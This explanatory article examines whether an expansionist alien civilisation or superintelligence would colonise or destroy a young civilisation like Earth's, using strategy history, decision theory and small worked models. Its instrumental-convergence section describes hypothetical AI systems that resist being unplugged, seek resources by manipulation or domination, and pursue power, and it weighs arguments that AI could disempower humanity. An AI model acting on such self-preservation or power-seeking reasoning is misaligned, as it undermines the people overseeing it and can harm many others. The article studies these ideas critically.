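# Whether an expansionist civilisation or AI would colonise a young civilisation before it expands

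## The question and the ideas it rests on

Suppose a civilisation has settled a few thousand star systems and is still spreading. One of its outposts picks up plainly artificial radio signals from a planet a hundred light-years away, and nothing suggests that the senders have settled beyond their own system. If they survive, they may begin to spread too, and would then compete for stars that the older civilisation expects to have for itself. The older civilisation could respond by taking over the planet before its inhabitants expand. In the discussion paper *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Wim Naudé argued that an alien artificial superintelligence might have good reason to do this to Earth.

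An expansionist agent, or expander, is a civilisation or artificial agent whose goals lead it to take control of ever more space, matter and energy. A young civilisation is a technological or soon-to-be technological society that has not yet spread beyond its home system. Humanity is the only known young civilisation, and nobody has observed an alien civilisation of any kind. Naudé cites an estimate of about 36 communicating civilisations in the Milky Way, but that figure comes from assumptions about how often life and technology arise. All reasoning about expanders is therefore about what such an agent would do if it existed and had certain goals, abilities and beliefs.

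### What the expander could do

Taking over the planet is one of six courses open to the expander:

- Colonise: take lasting control of the planet and its resources, whether or not the inhabitants survive.
- Strike: attack in order to destroy the civilisation or its capacity to act, without necessarily taking anything.
- Surround: occupy the neighbouring systems so that the young civilisation cannot expand, and leave its home system alone.
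- Take over by message: transmit something, such as a computer program, that gives the expander control once the receivers run it.
- Watch: observe the planet and put off the decision.
- Leave alone: carry on as though no signal had arrived.

Most of the formal models concern striking a young civilisation, which is easily confused with colonising it. A strike removes a possible rival but gives the attacker no new resources. Colonising brings in matter and energy, but the expander has to send machines or settlers that survive the journey and then hold what they take. So a proof that striking is rational would not show that colonising is, or vice versa. An agent short of raw material, for example, might colonise a planet whose inhabitants it had never seen as a threat.

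Writers also disagree about the resources an attack would take. The astronomer and novelist David Brin, in *Xenology*, an essay on the study of alien life, thinks interstellar war would take an enormous amount. In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) built a computer simulation of civilisations that can attack one another. They assume that an advanced civilisation would need negligible resources to build a weapon. Brin also mentions John Ball's suggestion that aliens watch the Earth as a kind of zoo or wildlife preserve, and a variant in which they are waiting for humanity to mature socially.

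### Prevention and pre-emption

Strategists distinguish two reasons for attacking first. According to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the United States Air Force, in a pre-emptive attack the attacker believes that the enemy is about to attack and that hitting first is better than being hit. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which RAND considers arguably the only unambiguous case in a century. In a preventive attack, the attacker expects the balance of power to shift against it and would rather fight now than later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981.

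A civilisation that has never left its own system cannot attack anyone a hundred light-years away. An expander at that distance faces no imminent attack, but it has to fear a change in relative strength over centuries or longer. Its problem is therefore one of prevention rather than pre-emption, although much of the literature uses the term "pre-emptive". Kuusela and Roy, for example, use it for eliminating a civilisation that presents a future threat.

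RAND also describes opportunistic aggression, a kind of first attack distinct from pre-emptive and preventive ones. The attacker either goes after something it wants while the victim is weak, or removes a power that might interfere with its plans against someone else. RAND's examples include Pearl Harbor, where Japan tried to cripple the American fleet before it could obstruct the conquest of Southeast Asia. An expander that wants a planet for its matter, and comes early because the planet is easier to take then, belongs in this category. The case for colonising a young civilisation usually combines opportunistic and preventive motives. The resources are a reason to take the planet at some point, and the prospect that its inhabitants will grow stronger is a reason to do it soon.

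The best-documented debate about prevention took place in Washington after 1945. Only the United States had atomic weapons until the Soviet test of August 1949, and it kept a large lead for some years afterwards. Some Americans wanted to use that lead while it lasted. Kuusela and Roy write that many people advocated a preventive strike, but RAND, their source, describes a handful of military leaders, officials, academics and journalists. Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, told a Boston crowd in August 1950 that the country should become the "first aggressor for peace". In May 1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a paper that proposed considering a deliberate war before the Soviet Union had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the American mainland.

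Truman turned down every such proposal. Eisenhower took the idea more seriously. He wrote to his Secretary of State in 1953 that an endless arms race might force them to ask whether they owed it to future generations to start the war at the best moment. But in January 1955 he approved a policy that rejected preventive war. Neither president ruled out a pre-emptive strike if a Soviet attack looked imminent, so the distinction between preventive and pre-emptive attacks mattered in practice.

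Several of the reasons for restraint were military. The American stockpile held fifty bombs in July 1948. A committee of senior officers reported in 1949 that the planned atomic offensive would cause 6 to 8 million casualties and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would neither bring about surrender nor keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe. Nobody had a plan for governing the Soviet Union afterwards. Allied governments feared being caught in the middle, and most of the officials who had a say thought the idea immoral.

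Some of this also applies to the expander. An attack that only partly succeeds would leave a survivor with a grievance, and colonising would mean occupying indefinitely. Allies and conscience would restrain the expander only if it had them. But the Soviet Union was a great power with a huge army when the Americans debated attacking it, whereas a young civilisation might be almost helpless. The American decision is therefore weaker evidence against colonising than it first appears.

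### Expected utility and games

RAND reduces the decision to attack first to two variables: how much better off the attacker would be for moving first, and how certain it is that the enemy will otherwise attack. Decision theory combines such quantities into an action's expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes to the agent, each weighted by its probability. In this theory, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

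Suppose colonising the planet is certain to give the expander 6 units of utility. Leaving it alone is worth 10 if the inhabitants stay at home and −50 if they become rivals. With a 10 per cent chance of rivalry, leaving them alone has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so colonising is better. With a 5 per cent chance, the figure is 7, so leaving them alone is better. The two options are equal at about 6.7 per cent. These payoffs are invented, but any real calculation would also depend on a probability that the expander has little means of measuring. RAND notes that beliefs about what an adversary will do in the long run tend to come from general models of how such powers behave, and rarely from specific intelligence about long-term plans. An expander would also have to rely on such models, and perhaps on very few examples.

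Many models, including Kuusela and Roy's, discount the future by multiplying a payoff by some factor below one for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99 a year, a payoff a thousand years away counts for about 1/23,000 of its full value. An agent that impatient would have little reason to found interstellar colonies, so the argument for colonising applies only to an agent that discounts very little or not at all.

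Game theory covers decisions whose outcomes also depend on what others choose. Three of its terms come up often in the literature on conflict between civilisations.

A dominant strategy is one that does best whatever the other players do. If two rival powers would each rather be armed whether or not the other is, then arming is dominant for both, even if both would be better off if neither were armed.

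A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. For example, two expanders might approach two equally good empty systems, where both lose if they pick the same one. One equilibrium is for the first to go left and the second right, and another is the reverse. Kuusela and Roy point out that playing an equilibrium strategy is optimal only if the others play the same equilibrium, and that there may be no obvious way to tell which one they have in mind.

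Backward induction solves a game of sequential moves by starting from the last move. Suppose a young civilisation threatens to wreck its own planet if anyone lands. If wrecking the planet would leave it worse off than submitting, it will not carry out the threat once settlers have landed, and an expander that works backward from that choice will land. If the inhabitants prefer ruin to submitting, they will carry out the threat, so the expander will stay away unless a wrecked planet is still worth having.

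### The Fermi question and the means of expansion

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked of extraterrestrials, "where is everybody?" The question is hard because the galaxy is very old compared with the time it would take to cross it. Michael Hart argued in a 1975 paper, summarised in Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), that a civilisation could send probes throughout the galaxy in 650,000 to 2 million years at a tenth of the speed of light. Naudé gives 500,000 years for the same speed. Settlement is slower, because each colony needs time to build up industry before it can send out its own ships. Brin reports a calculation by Eric Jones of Los Alamos that a growing sphere of settled systems could fill the galaxy within sixty million years, which is less than half a per cent of the age of the universe.

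Hart's scenario seems to demand an enormous number of probes. The usual answer is a self-replicating probe, often called a von Neumann probe after John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked on the theory of such machines. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* (2026) quotes the physicist Frank Tipler on how this reduces the cost, since the senders need to construct only a few. As Centauri Dreams describes the scheme, each probe would study the system it reached and use local resources to build another, which would travel to the next star.

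With such machines, the expander may already have a probe near any planet that starts to transmit. But a young civilisation that can build its own probes could spread from one system to very many with little further effort, which shortens the time in which the expander can still act easily. Expansion by crewed ships would give more warning. Brin guesses that a species limited to a tenth of light speed would need ten to thirty thousand years to plant colonies three hundred light-years from home.

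No signal or ship can travel faster than light, so an expander learns about a young civilisation late and reaches it later still. Radio signals from a planet a hundred light-years away are a century old when the expander receives them. A ship that leaves at once at a tenth of light speed takes another thousand years, by which time the civilisation has had 1,100 years to develop since the broadcast. The expander therefore has to base its decision on a prediction of what the civilisation will have become when the ship arrives.

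The absence of visitors is evidence against common, long-established expanders that seize promising planets, because one of them should probably have reached the Earth before humans evolved. Naudé counts more than seventy-five proposed explanations for this absence. Hart, Tipler and Jones conclude that this part of the galaxy is uninhabited. William Newman and Carl Sagan suggested that advanced cultures stop growing and so face little pressure to spread. In another group of explanations, something destroys civilisations as they appear.

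### Where the idea came from

That last family goes back to science fiction. Fred Saberhagen's stories, published from 1963, featured berserkers, self-reproducing machines that destroy life wherever they find it. Brin (1983), in *The Great Silence*, brought the idea into the scientific debate as one possible reason why the galaxy is not full of spacefaring species or their machines. A single release of such probes, anywhere, could keep the whole galaxy quiet. In the *Xenology* essay, Brin suggests that a civilisation might have released the berserkers by mistake. He also gives a version by the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford in which a paranoid species releases them deliberately to prevent competition. It fills the galaxy with self-replicating probes that home in on new radio traffic and bomb the source.

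Benford's species strikes preventively but does not colonise. This is a little odd, since an agent able to fill the galaxy with bombs could presumably fill it with settlements and also use the stars. The best-known expression of the fear of other civilisations is Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), in which civilisations that cannot trust one another hide, and destroy any others they detect.

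A separate line of work applies economic reasoning to space travel and settlement. In 1978 the economist Paul Krugman worked out how interest should accrue on goods that travel between stars at close to the speed of light. John Hickman studied the financing of very large space projects in 1999 and found that the long wait for a return is a serious obstacle. Mars, for example, might become habitable only 700 years after terraforming began. In 2018 Anders Sandberg analysed races to settle space and suggested that it may be better to build up resources at home first, because the civilisation with the most resources shuts the other out completely. Naudé, who draws on all three, combined the dark forest with the race for resources and replaced the alien settlers with an artificial superintelligence.

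## The argument for colonising first, premise by premise

Naudé gives two reasons why an alien superintelligence might endanger the Earth. One is the dark forest argument for striking first. The other, which he calls the Galactic Colonization Imperative, is that physical resources are finite and will eventually limit economic growth on any single planet, so civilisations will want to spread. If many do, they will race one another for the galaxy. An alien superintelligence may therefore have a "strong strategic economic incentive", "reflected in its utility function" (which scores each outcome by how much the agent wants it), to colonise the Earth before humans start settling space.

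He supports his argument for striking with game trees and payoffs, but his argument for colonising is only in prose, with no payoffs, probabilities or comparison with the superintelligence's other options. Anyone who wants to test the colonisation argument therefore has to reconstruct it first. Daily Maverick's *Predictors of AI doom may have too little imagination, not too much* (2024), an opinion article that restates the paper for a general audience, includes the argument for striking but omits the one for colonising.

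### Selection, duty and self-defence

Naudé names natural selection, which may favour civilisations that expand, as one of three forces that would drive civilisations into the galaxy. Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, makes a similar assumption, because to expand rapidly the founders need to build only one probe that can copy itself and carries detailed enough instructions. Most civilisations might choose not to build one, but the few that did would end up with nearly all the resources in the universe.

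This claim is about who will hold most of space after a very long time. It makes expanders worth thinking about even if they are rare, as Olson accepts they must be to fit what astronomers observe. But a civilisation content at home gains no reason to spread just by learning that others will outgrow it.

The moral argument for colonising early comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper on "astronomical waste". Bostrom estimated that every century of delay in colonising the local supercluster, the large group of galaxies around the Milky Way, forfeits the potential for about 10<sup>38</sup> human lives. This is a reason for somebody to settle the stars soon, but a much weaker reason for an alien to get there before humans. An agent that counts all lives equally loses something only if humans would fill the stars more slowly or less well than it would. An agent that counts only its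 own kind loses by coming second, but it would have little need for a moral argument to want the stars for itself.

On self-defence, Naudé relies on a passage from Miller and Felton's *The Fermi paradox, Bayes’ rule, and existential risk management* (2017). More broadly, the paper is about what the absence of visible aliens implies about ways of surviving existential risks, which could wipe out a civilisation or permanently cripple it. In one example, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Miller and Felton argue that a friendly AI that got out of control might have left traces astronomers could see, so the lack of traces is some evidence that civilisations have not repeatedly tried and failed to build one. They add that earlier civilisations may have avoided trying because they found it too difficult or too dangerous.

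In the passage that Naudé quotes, they argue that a civilisation that leaves its neighbourhood unsettled risks losing resources to others and eventually "being overcome by them". Even a peaceful species with no wish to leave home should see that evolution on a distant planet could produce an imperialistic or murderous species. Settling the neighbourhood might then be "a prudent means of self-defense".

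James Miller, an economist at Smith College, has applied the same reasoning to civilisations that prefer virtual reality to space travel. *New Approaches on What the Fermi Paradox Means for the Future* (2020), a summary of one of his lectures, gives his example of people living in a simulated heaven, which still runs on a physical server that anyone with a club could smash. However, Miller thinks aliens are less likely to cause human extinction in the next few centuries than bioterrorism or runaway machine intelligence.

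The self-defence argument is for occupying nearby space, most of which is presumably empty, not for seizing inhabited planets. Naudé, not Miller and Felton, extends it to taking the Earth. Miller and Felton do expect at least a few aliens to want to interfere in the development of other sentient species, but the motives they list include helping those species and converting them to a religion.

His source for the race, Sandberg's *Space races* (2018), has a similar gap. It derives its result, that the richest competitor shuts out the rest, for two groups of the same species that start from the same place at the same time and know each other's plans. The richer group can send equally heavy probes to the same destinations and use its extra energy to make them faster. An expander with thousands of systems would be far richer than a civilisation with one. If Sandberg's result carries over, the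 expander could reach most destinations first with faster probes and leave the young civilisation's planet alone. The young civilisation would be first only to the stars around its own home, where it had a large head start in distance.

### The premises

Colonising a young civilisation first would be rational if all seven of these premises held. Each comes with something that would make it false.

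1. The agent always values more resources. This fails if it can do everything it wants with what it already has.
2. Resources are finite and contested, so the agent loses whatever the young civilisation takes. This fails if the two would never want the same stars.
3. The young civilisation would probably expand if nobody interfered. This fails if most such civilisations die out or stay at home.
4. Acting now is cheaper than acting later. This fails if the agent's strength grows at least as fast as its rival's.
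5. The agent can detect the young civilisation and arrive in time. This fails if the civilisation has already spread when the ships get there.
6. No other course does nearly as well. This fails if, for example, the agent can protect its claims by settling the surrounding systems.
7. Nobody punishes the act. This fails if the victims or a powerful witness can retaliate.

Naudé argues for the first two premises and takes the third for granted. On the agent's abilities, he expects a superintelligence with a few million years' head start to be able to destroy other civilisations easily from a distance. Occupying and holding a planet would require more than that. He notes that an attacker might hesitate to strike for fear of revealing its position. In a footnote he adds that joining the race to colonise the galaxy is risky too, because a civilisation that seems to be expanding rapidly may provoke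 a pre-emptive strike. He does not weigh that risk against the gains, or discuss whether waiting would be worse or whether another course would work as well.

### Would it want the stars, and would anyone compete for them?

Naudé has doubts about his own starting point, because evolution shaped human ideas about rivalry and an artificial mind would have a different history. He cites a suggestion by Gale and colleagues that superintelligences might see one another neither as threats nor as resources, and might prefer to cooperate or keep apart. He also cites Michael Lampton, who expects advanced civilisations to explore by remote sensing and to make whatever they need from local matter and energy. That would remove the motive for trade and for most conquest, but it would not satisfy an agent that wants as much matter as possible, since local matter runs out. Olson describes how such an agent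 could arise by accident if someone switches on a self-improving AI with a crude goal, such as "maximize performance", that does not limit it to the solar system.

A race to colonise the galaxy is hard to reconcile with the absence of visitors, and Naudé considers three explanations. One is Robin Hanson's model of "grabby" civilisations, in which humanity has appeared early. The other two help explain the absence but weaken the case for colonising a young civilisation.

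In the percolation model, colonisation spreads unevenly and leaves huge voids between densely settled regions. The Earth may lie in one of these voids, which would explain the lack of visitors. But if expanders routinely leave large regions empty, a young civilisation inside one of them has no competitors, at least for a long time.

The Great Filter is the idea that at least one step between simple life and a galactic civilisation is extremely hard. Naudé presents it through a formula by Verendel and Häggström in which the number of galaxy-colonising civilisations is *Npq*. Here *N* is the number of planets where life can start, *p* is the chance that such a planet produces human-level intelligent life, and *q* is the chance that this life goes on to colonise its galaxy. *N* may be larger than 7 × 10<sup>20</sup>, yet no galactic civilisation is visible, so *p*, *q* or both must be very small.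 Naudé concludes that *p* is very small.

The expander needs to know *q*, the chance that the young civilisation will become a rival. Finding a second technological species gives it some evidence about *q*, because the find shows that intelligent life is less rare than it might have been. If the sky is otherwise quiet, the expander should lower its estimate of how often such life spreads. Bostrom uses the same reasoning when he hopes that the search for alien life finds nothing, because if life starts easily, the hard step probably lies ahead. The expander's own success shows that expansion is possible, but not that it is usual, since only a civilisation that had expanded would face this decision.

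A more specific reason to expect a low *q* comes from work by Dutil and Dumas, cited by Naudé, which suggests that most civilisations would suffer an economic collapse before they had the technology to expand. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) discusses a related idea, the "Sustainability Solution", in which exponential growth cannot last and a fast-growing civilisation may collapse after it has colonised the galaxy. A collapse that late would do little to help a competitor, because the young civilisation would already have taken the stars and used some of them up, although the expander might eventually recover the rest.

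### Cheap enough, soon enough and unpunished

The case for acting early depends on how quickly a young civilisation becomes hard to conquer. Sandberg assumes that a mature civilisation can make itself impossible to rob, because if it can convert matter into energy, it can burn its resources before an invader gets them. The invader will then have used up its own resources and gained nothing. Olson assumes that nobody conquers space that is already settled. He expects technology to reach its physical limits suddenly, by cosmic standards, so every expanding civilisation will already be as advanced as it can be and none will have an edge over the others. If either is right, the expander has to act before the young civilisation matures.

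The more suddenly a young civilisation matures, the more reason an expander has to act early, but the less likely the expander is to arrive in time. In Naudé's account of how AI would develop on Earth, a machine that learned to improve itself would become superintelligent very rapidly, and about forty years later it would be the single highest decision-maker on the planet. No ship could travel more than forty light-years in forty years, and a ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light would cover only four. The argument therefore works best if the expander is already nearby or the young civilisation develops slowly.

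Writers disagree most openly about the premise concerning punishment. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), Korhonen's paper on interstellar deterrence, cites simulation experiments in which cooperative civilisations tend to outcompete aggressive ones. *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) builds on Korhonen to argue that a dense network of friendly civilisations would have a collective defence that no lone civilisation could match. It argues that they would destroy self-replicating probes like those in Frank Tipler's argument, which it classes as pathologically hostile. An expander would then be in danger as soon as it launched, even if it never touched an inhabited planet. Nobody has observed such a network, but an expander could not be sure that it was alone.

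### A simple model

An inequality shows how the premises trade off against one another. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it compares only two courses: taking the young civilisation now, and leaving it alone for good. The quantities are:

- *S*, the value of the young civilisation's home system to the expander
- *A*, the value of what the young civilisation would later take from the expander
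- *q*, the chance that the young civilisation expands
- *c*, the cost of taking it
- *r*, the chance that somebody punishes the expander for doing so
- *L*, the expander's loss in that case
- *V*, what the young civilisation is worth to the expander if it survives undisturbed, for instance as something to study

Taking the young civilisation has an expected value of *S* − *c* − *rL*. Leaving it alone has an expected value of *V* − *qA*. Taking it therefore pays when

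*S* + *qA* > *c* + *rL* + *V*.

The model assumes that the takeover always succeeds and prevents any later expansion. It also assumes that an agent values a thousand systems a thousand times as much as one, which is not true of every agent.

Suppose the home system is worth 1 unit to the expander, taking the system would use up 0.1 units, and the young civilisation would later take 1,000 units from the expander. Suppose also that the expander would lose 10,000 units if punished, and that it places no value on leaving the young civilisation undisturbed. The result then depends on the two probabilities.

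| Chance of expansion (*q*) | Chance of punishment (*r*) | *S* + *qA* | *c* + *rL* + *V* | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 501 | 100.1 | Take |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 501 | 600.1 | Leave alone |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 51 | 100.1 | Leave alone |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 100.1 | Leave alone |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | Take |

*S*, *c* and *V* hardly matter at these values, so colonising first is better roughly when *qA* is greater than *rL*. The loss from punishment here is ten times what the rival would take, so the rival has to be more than about ten times as likely to expand as somebody is to punish the expander. If the rival has an even chance of expanding, colonising first stops being the better choice when the chance of punishment reaches about 5 per cent. If the chance of punishment is 1 per cent, it stops being the better choice when the rival's chance of expanding falls below about 10 per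 cent.

Almost all of the value of colonising a young civilisation comes from the stars it would otherwise claim. Its planet contributes only 1 unit out of 501. If the civilisation were certain never to expand, its home system would be worth taking only if the chance of punishment were below about 1 in 11,000. This changes how Naudé's argument should be read, because he writes of an incentive to colonise the Earth, as though the Earth were the main thing to gain.

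The assumption that *A* is far larger than *S* is reasonable if the rival could spread. Sandberg puts the number of possible targets at about 10<sup>10</sup> stars in the galaxy and 10<sup>22</sup> in the reachable universe. He also calculates that the matter in one solar system, if converted perfectly into energy, would be enough to send probes to all of them at about 96 per cent of the speed of light, with thousands of tonnes of machinery for each. In a paper described on Centauri Dreams, the astronomer David Kipping extends the old argument about galaxy-filling probes to other galaxies, because machines should be able to endure the journey.

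But *A* includes only what the expander would otherwise have had, which may be much less than everything the rival could reach. Miller and Felton mention two losses: resources that others take first, and eventual defeat. If mature civilisations cannot rob one another, as Sandberg and Olson assume, an expander that has reached maturity need not fear defeat and can lose only stars nobody has claimed yet. Sandberg finds that most of the stars worth racing for lie at about the typical distance between civilisations. Nearer stars are probably free but few, and others will probably have taken the more distant ones before a probe arrives. The expander also keeps every star its faster probes would reach first. *A* might then be a few dozen systems around the young civilisation's home. With *A* at 50 and the other numbers from the first row of the table, the comparison is 26 against 100.1, so leaving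 the young civilisation alone is better.

By the same inequality, a threat to wreck the planet may not deter an expander. If the inhabitants destroy everything of value as the ships land, *S* falls to zero, but removing a rival is still worth an expected 500 units to the expander, and colonising takes only 100.1. Sandberg allows for this when he says that invading is irrational unless the invader has goals other than resources. Here the other goal is to stop the rival from taking resources elsewhere.

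An expander with these values has little reason to prefer colonising to striking. A successful strike would also remove the rival, and the expander would forgo only the planet, worth 1 unit. It would lose 10,000 units if punished, so a difference of one in 10,000 in the chance of punishment matters as much as the planet. The expander would probably choose whichever method was less likely to bring retaliation. If that was a strike, it could still colonise the empty system later.

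## What an agent must want for the argument to apply

An expander that values a thousand systems a thousand times as much as one hardly cares whether it strikes a young civilisation or colonises it, but agents with other goals would care a great deal. The literature tends to conflate wanting resources, wanting safety, and wanting to change or remove other beings. Naudé quotes a few sentences from Miller and Felton in which all three motives appear.

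An agent's motive for colonising determines whether it would still come if the planet were lifeless, or if the inhabitants were certain never to leave home. An agent that wants matter would come in both cases, and one that fears rivals would come in neither. An agent that wants to convert the inhabitants to its religion would ignore a lifeless planet but would visit people who never travel.

| Course | Wanting resources | Wanting safety | Wanting to change or remove others |
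|---|---|---|---|
| Colonise | Yes, if the gains repay the cost | Only if holding the planet is the surest way to disarm it | Yes, to rule or convert the inhabitants |
| Strike | Only to protect resources elsewhere | Yes, if nobody is likely to retaliate | Yes, if the agent wants them gone |
| Surround | Yes, to secure the stars they would claim | Partly, since they could still arm themselves at home | Only to limit what they become |
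| Take over by message | Yes, if it is cheaper than sending ships | Yes, unless the message exposes the sender | Yes |
| Watch | Only while preparing to act | Yes, to learn when they become dangerous | Only to choose the moment to step in |
| Leave alone | Yes, if other stars are cheaper to take | Yes, if acting is the greater danger | Only if it wants them to develop unaided |

The main reasons to colonise a young civilisation are wanting resources and wanting to change others. Fear alone is a weak reason, because an agent that is only afraid has no use for the planet once the young civilisation is harmless.

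### Why different goals can lead to the same means

Only some agents want to change or remove others, but nearly all may want resources and safety. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals (the things they want for their own sake) will want some of the same means. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

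Omohundro's later essay, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot would resist being unplugged, because it couldn't win games while unplugged. It would also want money to buy chess books and computing power to search more moves. Since most resources are in space, such systems would want to explore it. Arriving early would let them use what they found for longer and keep others from using it. Damage is usually local, so a system could also protect itself by keeping copies in many places, which gives it a reason to spread even without rivals.

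When others already hold the resources, Omohundro expects systems to get them by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". He does not rank these methods, and an agent's choice among them depends on what it would lose by using each. He also expects systems to get more out of the matter and energy they already have. So an agent can want more resources without wanting any particular planet.

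The standard statement of instrumental convergence (Bostrom 2012) is that some means raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this inference. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may pass up a means that would serve one of them very well.

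Thorstad criticises the argument that AI systems would seek power and permanently disempower humanity. That argument needs the still stronger claim that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Most people want money, but few rob banks to get it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The case for colonising a young civilisation has a similar gap. Convergence suggests that the civilisation's matter would be useful to an expander. It does not show that the expander would choose to collect that matter, or would do so where somebody lives.

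Thorstad describes two reasons an agent might take that last step. It might give far too little weight to the harm, or it might mind the harm but want something else so much that the gain outweighs it. The second possibility is serious for an expander because the stakes are so large. If it dislikes destroying a civilisation as much as losing a hundred systems, it will still destroy the civilisation to secure a thousand systems. Thorstad argues against expecting such extreme goals, partly because language models understand human morality. GPT-4o, for instance, rejected his suggestion of giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But that model learned from human writing, so its answer is a poor guide to how a machine built by aliens would behave.

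Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial defence of convergence. He models an agent that faces a tree of choices and chance events and maximises expected utility. To represent ignorance of what the agent wants, he draws its utility function at random, with no bias towards any outcome. He finds that power, on several definitions, is a convergent goal for such agents. But he proves that no convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face. For example, an expander might have to choose between a thousand systems that everyone can see and a hundred that it can hide. Each option gives it abilities that the other does not, and which is better may depend on its final goals.

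According to Tarsney, convergence predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. It should therefore predict more about an expander that is sure it has no equal than about one that suspects stronger civilisations are watching.

### The same two goals without colonies

Lane argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that a civilisation seeking survival and resources would hide, spy and kill but not colonise widely. He calls this the dual-goals hypothesis. Since nobody can know an alien civilisation's ultimate goals, he sets them aside and treats these two instrumental goals as the only ones.

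Lane argues that an advanced civilisation would have little need for matter from other stars, because it would have plenty of energy, a stable population and the means to recycle, find substitutes and mine around its own star. Carrying materials between stars would take more resources than producing them at home. Information is much easier to send, and a living planet holds a great deal of it. Lane's example is Velcro, which George de Mestral invented after burdock seeds stuck to his clothes. A civilisation on a planet without hooked seeds might never think of it.

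If the older civilisation's goal is survival, the same planet is a danger, because its inhabitants might advance quickly or reveal the older civilisation's position to a stronger one. Lane therefore expects the older civilisation to conceal itself and search for others. He sketches a strategy in which self-replicating probes spread through the galaxy's disc in about five million years, at an average of 1 per cent of the speed of light. They settle on lifeless bodies, and each watches a region 100 light-years in radius. When a planet looks promising, they send more probes there, ideally before a technological civilisation arises. These probes secretly collect information until the inhabitants' technology makes them more dangerous than informative, and then destroy the threat.

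Lane accepts that a civilisation might settle a few other places in case of local disasters, such as the death of its star, but he sees no motive for going further. The home world would have to pay for the programme, and human states have never run large colonial programmes for the colonists' benefit, but for resources, or for power, prestige and security. Materials would cost too much to ship, and probes can gather information without settlers. Colonies also wouldn't form a protective buffer, as Russia's neighbours did by forcing invaders to fight their way through, because a stealthy attacker could pass between inhabited systems.

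Colonies would also create dangers. Anyone who found one colony would probably find the rest, so Lane considers an empire of 100 planets 100 times as observable as a single planet. Colonies hundreds or thousands of light-years apart would diverge in culture and biology, and might come to fear one another.

The argument about shipping costs works only for an agent that wants materials brought home. An agent that wants paperclips or happy minds to exist, wherever they are, can use matter where it finds it. Lane himself mentions Bostrom's paperclip-making computer as an agent that would gather as much matter as possible. His claim that advanced civilisations need little matter is therefore an assumption about their ultimate goals, which he says are unknowable. The worry about colonies growing apart is also weaker for an AI. Omohundro expects such systems to guard their goals against change,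 so an AI's copies might keep following the same plan.

The argument from visibility is harder to answer because it applies whatever the agent wants. It depends on whether somebody dangerous is watching. Settling openly could be fatal if so, but otherwise an agent that wants matter gives up a galaxy without becoming any safer. The hypothesis also implies that alien probes are probably near the Earth already, and Lane concedes that no conclusive evidence supports this.

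### How much more is worth

Two agents that want more space may still differ in how much risk they will accept to get it. Suppose an expander holds 1,000,000 systems and can secure 1,000 more by taking a young civilisation, but doing so carries a small chance that somebody retaliates and leaves the expander with a single system.

If its utility is linear, meaning that it rises in proportion to the number of systems, the expander accepts a chance of ruin of up to about 0.1 per cent. If its utility is logarithmic, every doubling of its territory is worth the same, so an extra thousand systems matter less the more it has. It then accepts a chance of at most ln(1.001) / ln(1,001,000), or about 0.007 per cent. Value might also grow faster than the resources behind it, as Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković allow in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. If utility rises with the square of the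 number of systems, the limit is about 0.2 per cent.

The table gives the highest chance of ruin that each expander would accept for 1,000 more systems.

| Systems already held | Square | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.007% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0002% | 0.0001% | 0.000005% |

In these examples, how much the expander already owns matters more than its attitude to risk. A new expander with a thousand systems might gamble on gaining a thousand more, but an old one with a billion would be reckless to risk everything for the same gain.

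A large expander may not be at risk of losing everything at once, though. Suppose it owns a million systems and hopes to gain a thousand more, but would lose 10,000 and gain nothing if there were retaliation. It would accept a risk of retaliation of up to about 9 per cent, whether its utility was linear or logarithmic. Diminishing returns make an agent much more cautious only when it could lose a large share of what it has.

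They also do little to weaken the safety motive. Suppose the young civilisation has a 0.02 per cent chance of ruining the expander, and attacking it carries a 0.01 per cent chance of equally ruinous retaliation. Whether or not it attacks, the expander will either keep what it has now or lose almost everything. Any agent that prefers to keep what it has will take the smaller risk and attack, whatever the shape of its utility function. An agent that doesn't want more resources may therefore still attack to protect itself.

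The same is true of an agent with a bounded goal, one that can be fully achieved. Once it has all it needs, it should accept no risk to gain another thousand systems, but it still has something to protect. It may even have a use for more resources. An agent that wants one perfect monument could use spare stars to guard the monument or to check again that it is perfect. Each check makes success slightly more likely, so the agent stops only when the drawbacks of another check outweigh that small improvement.

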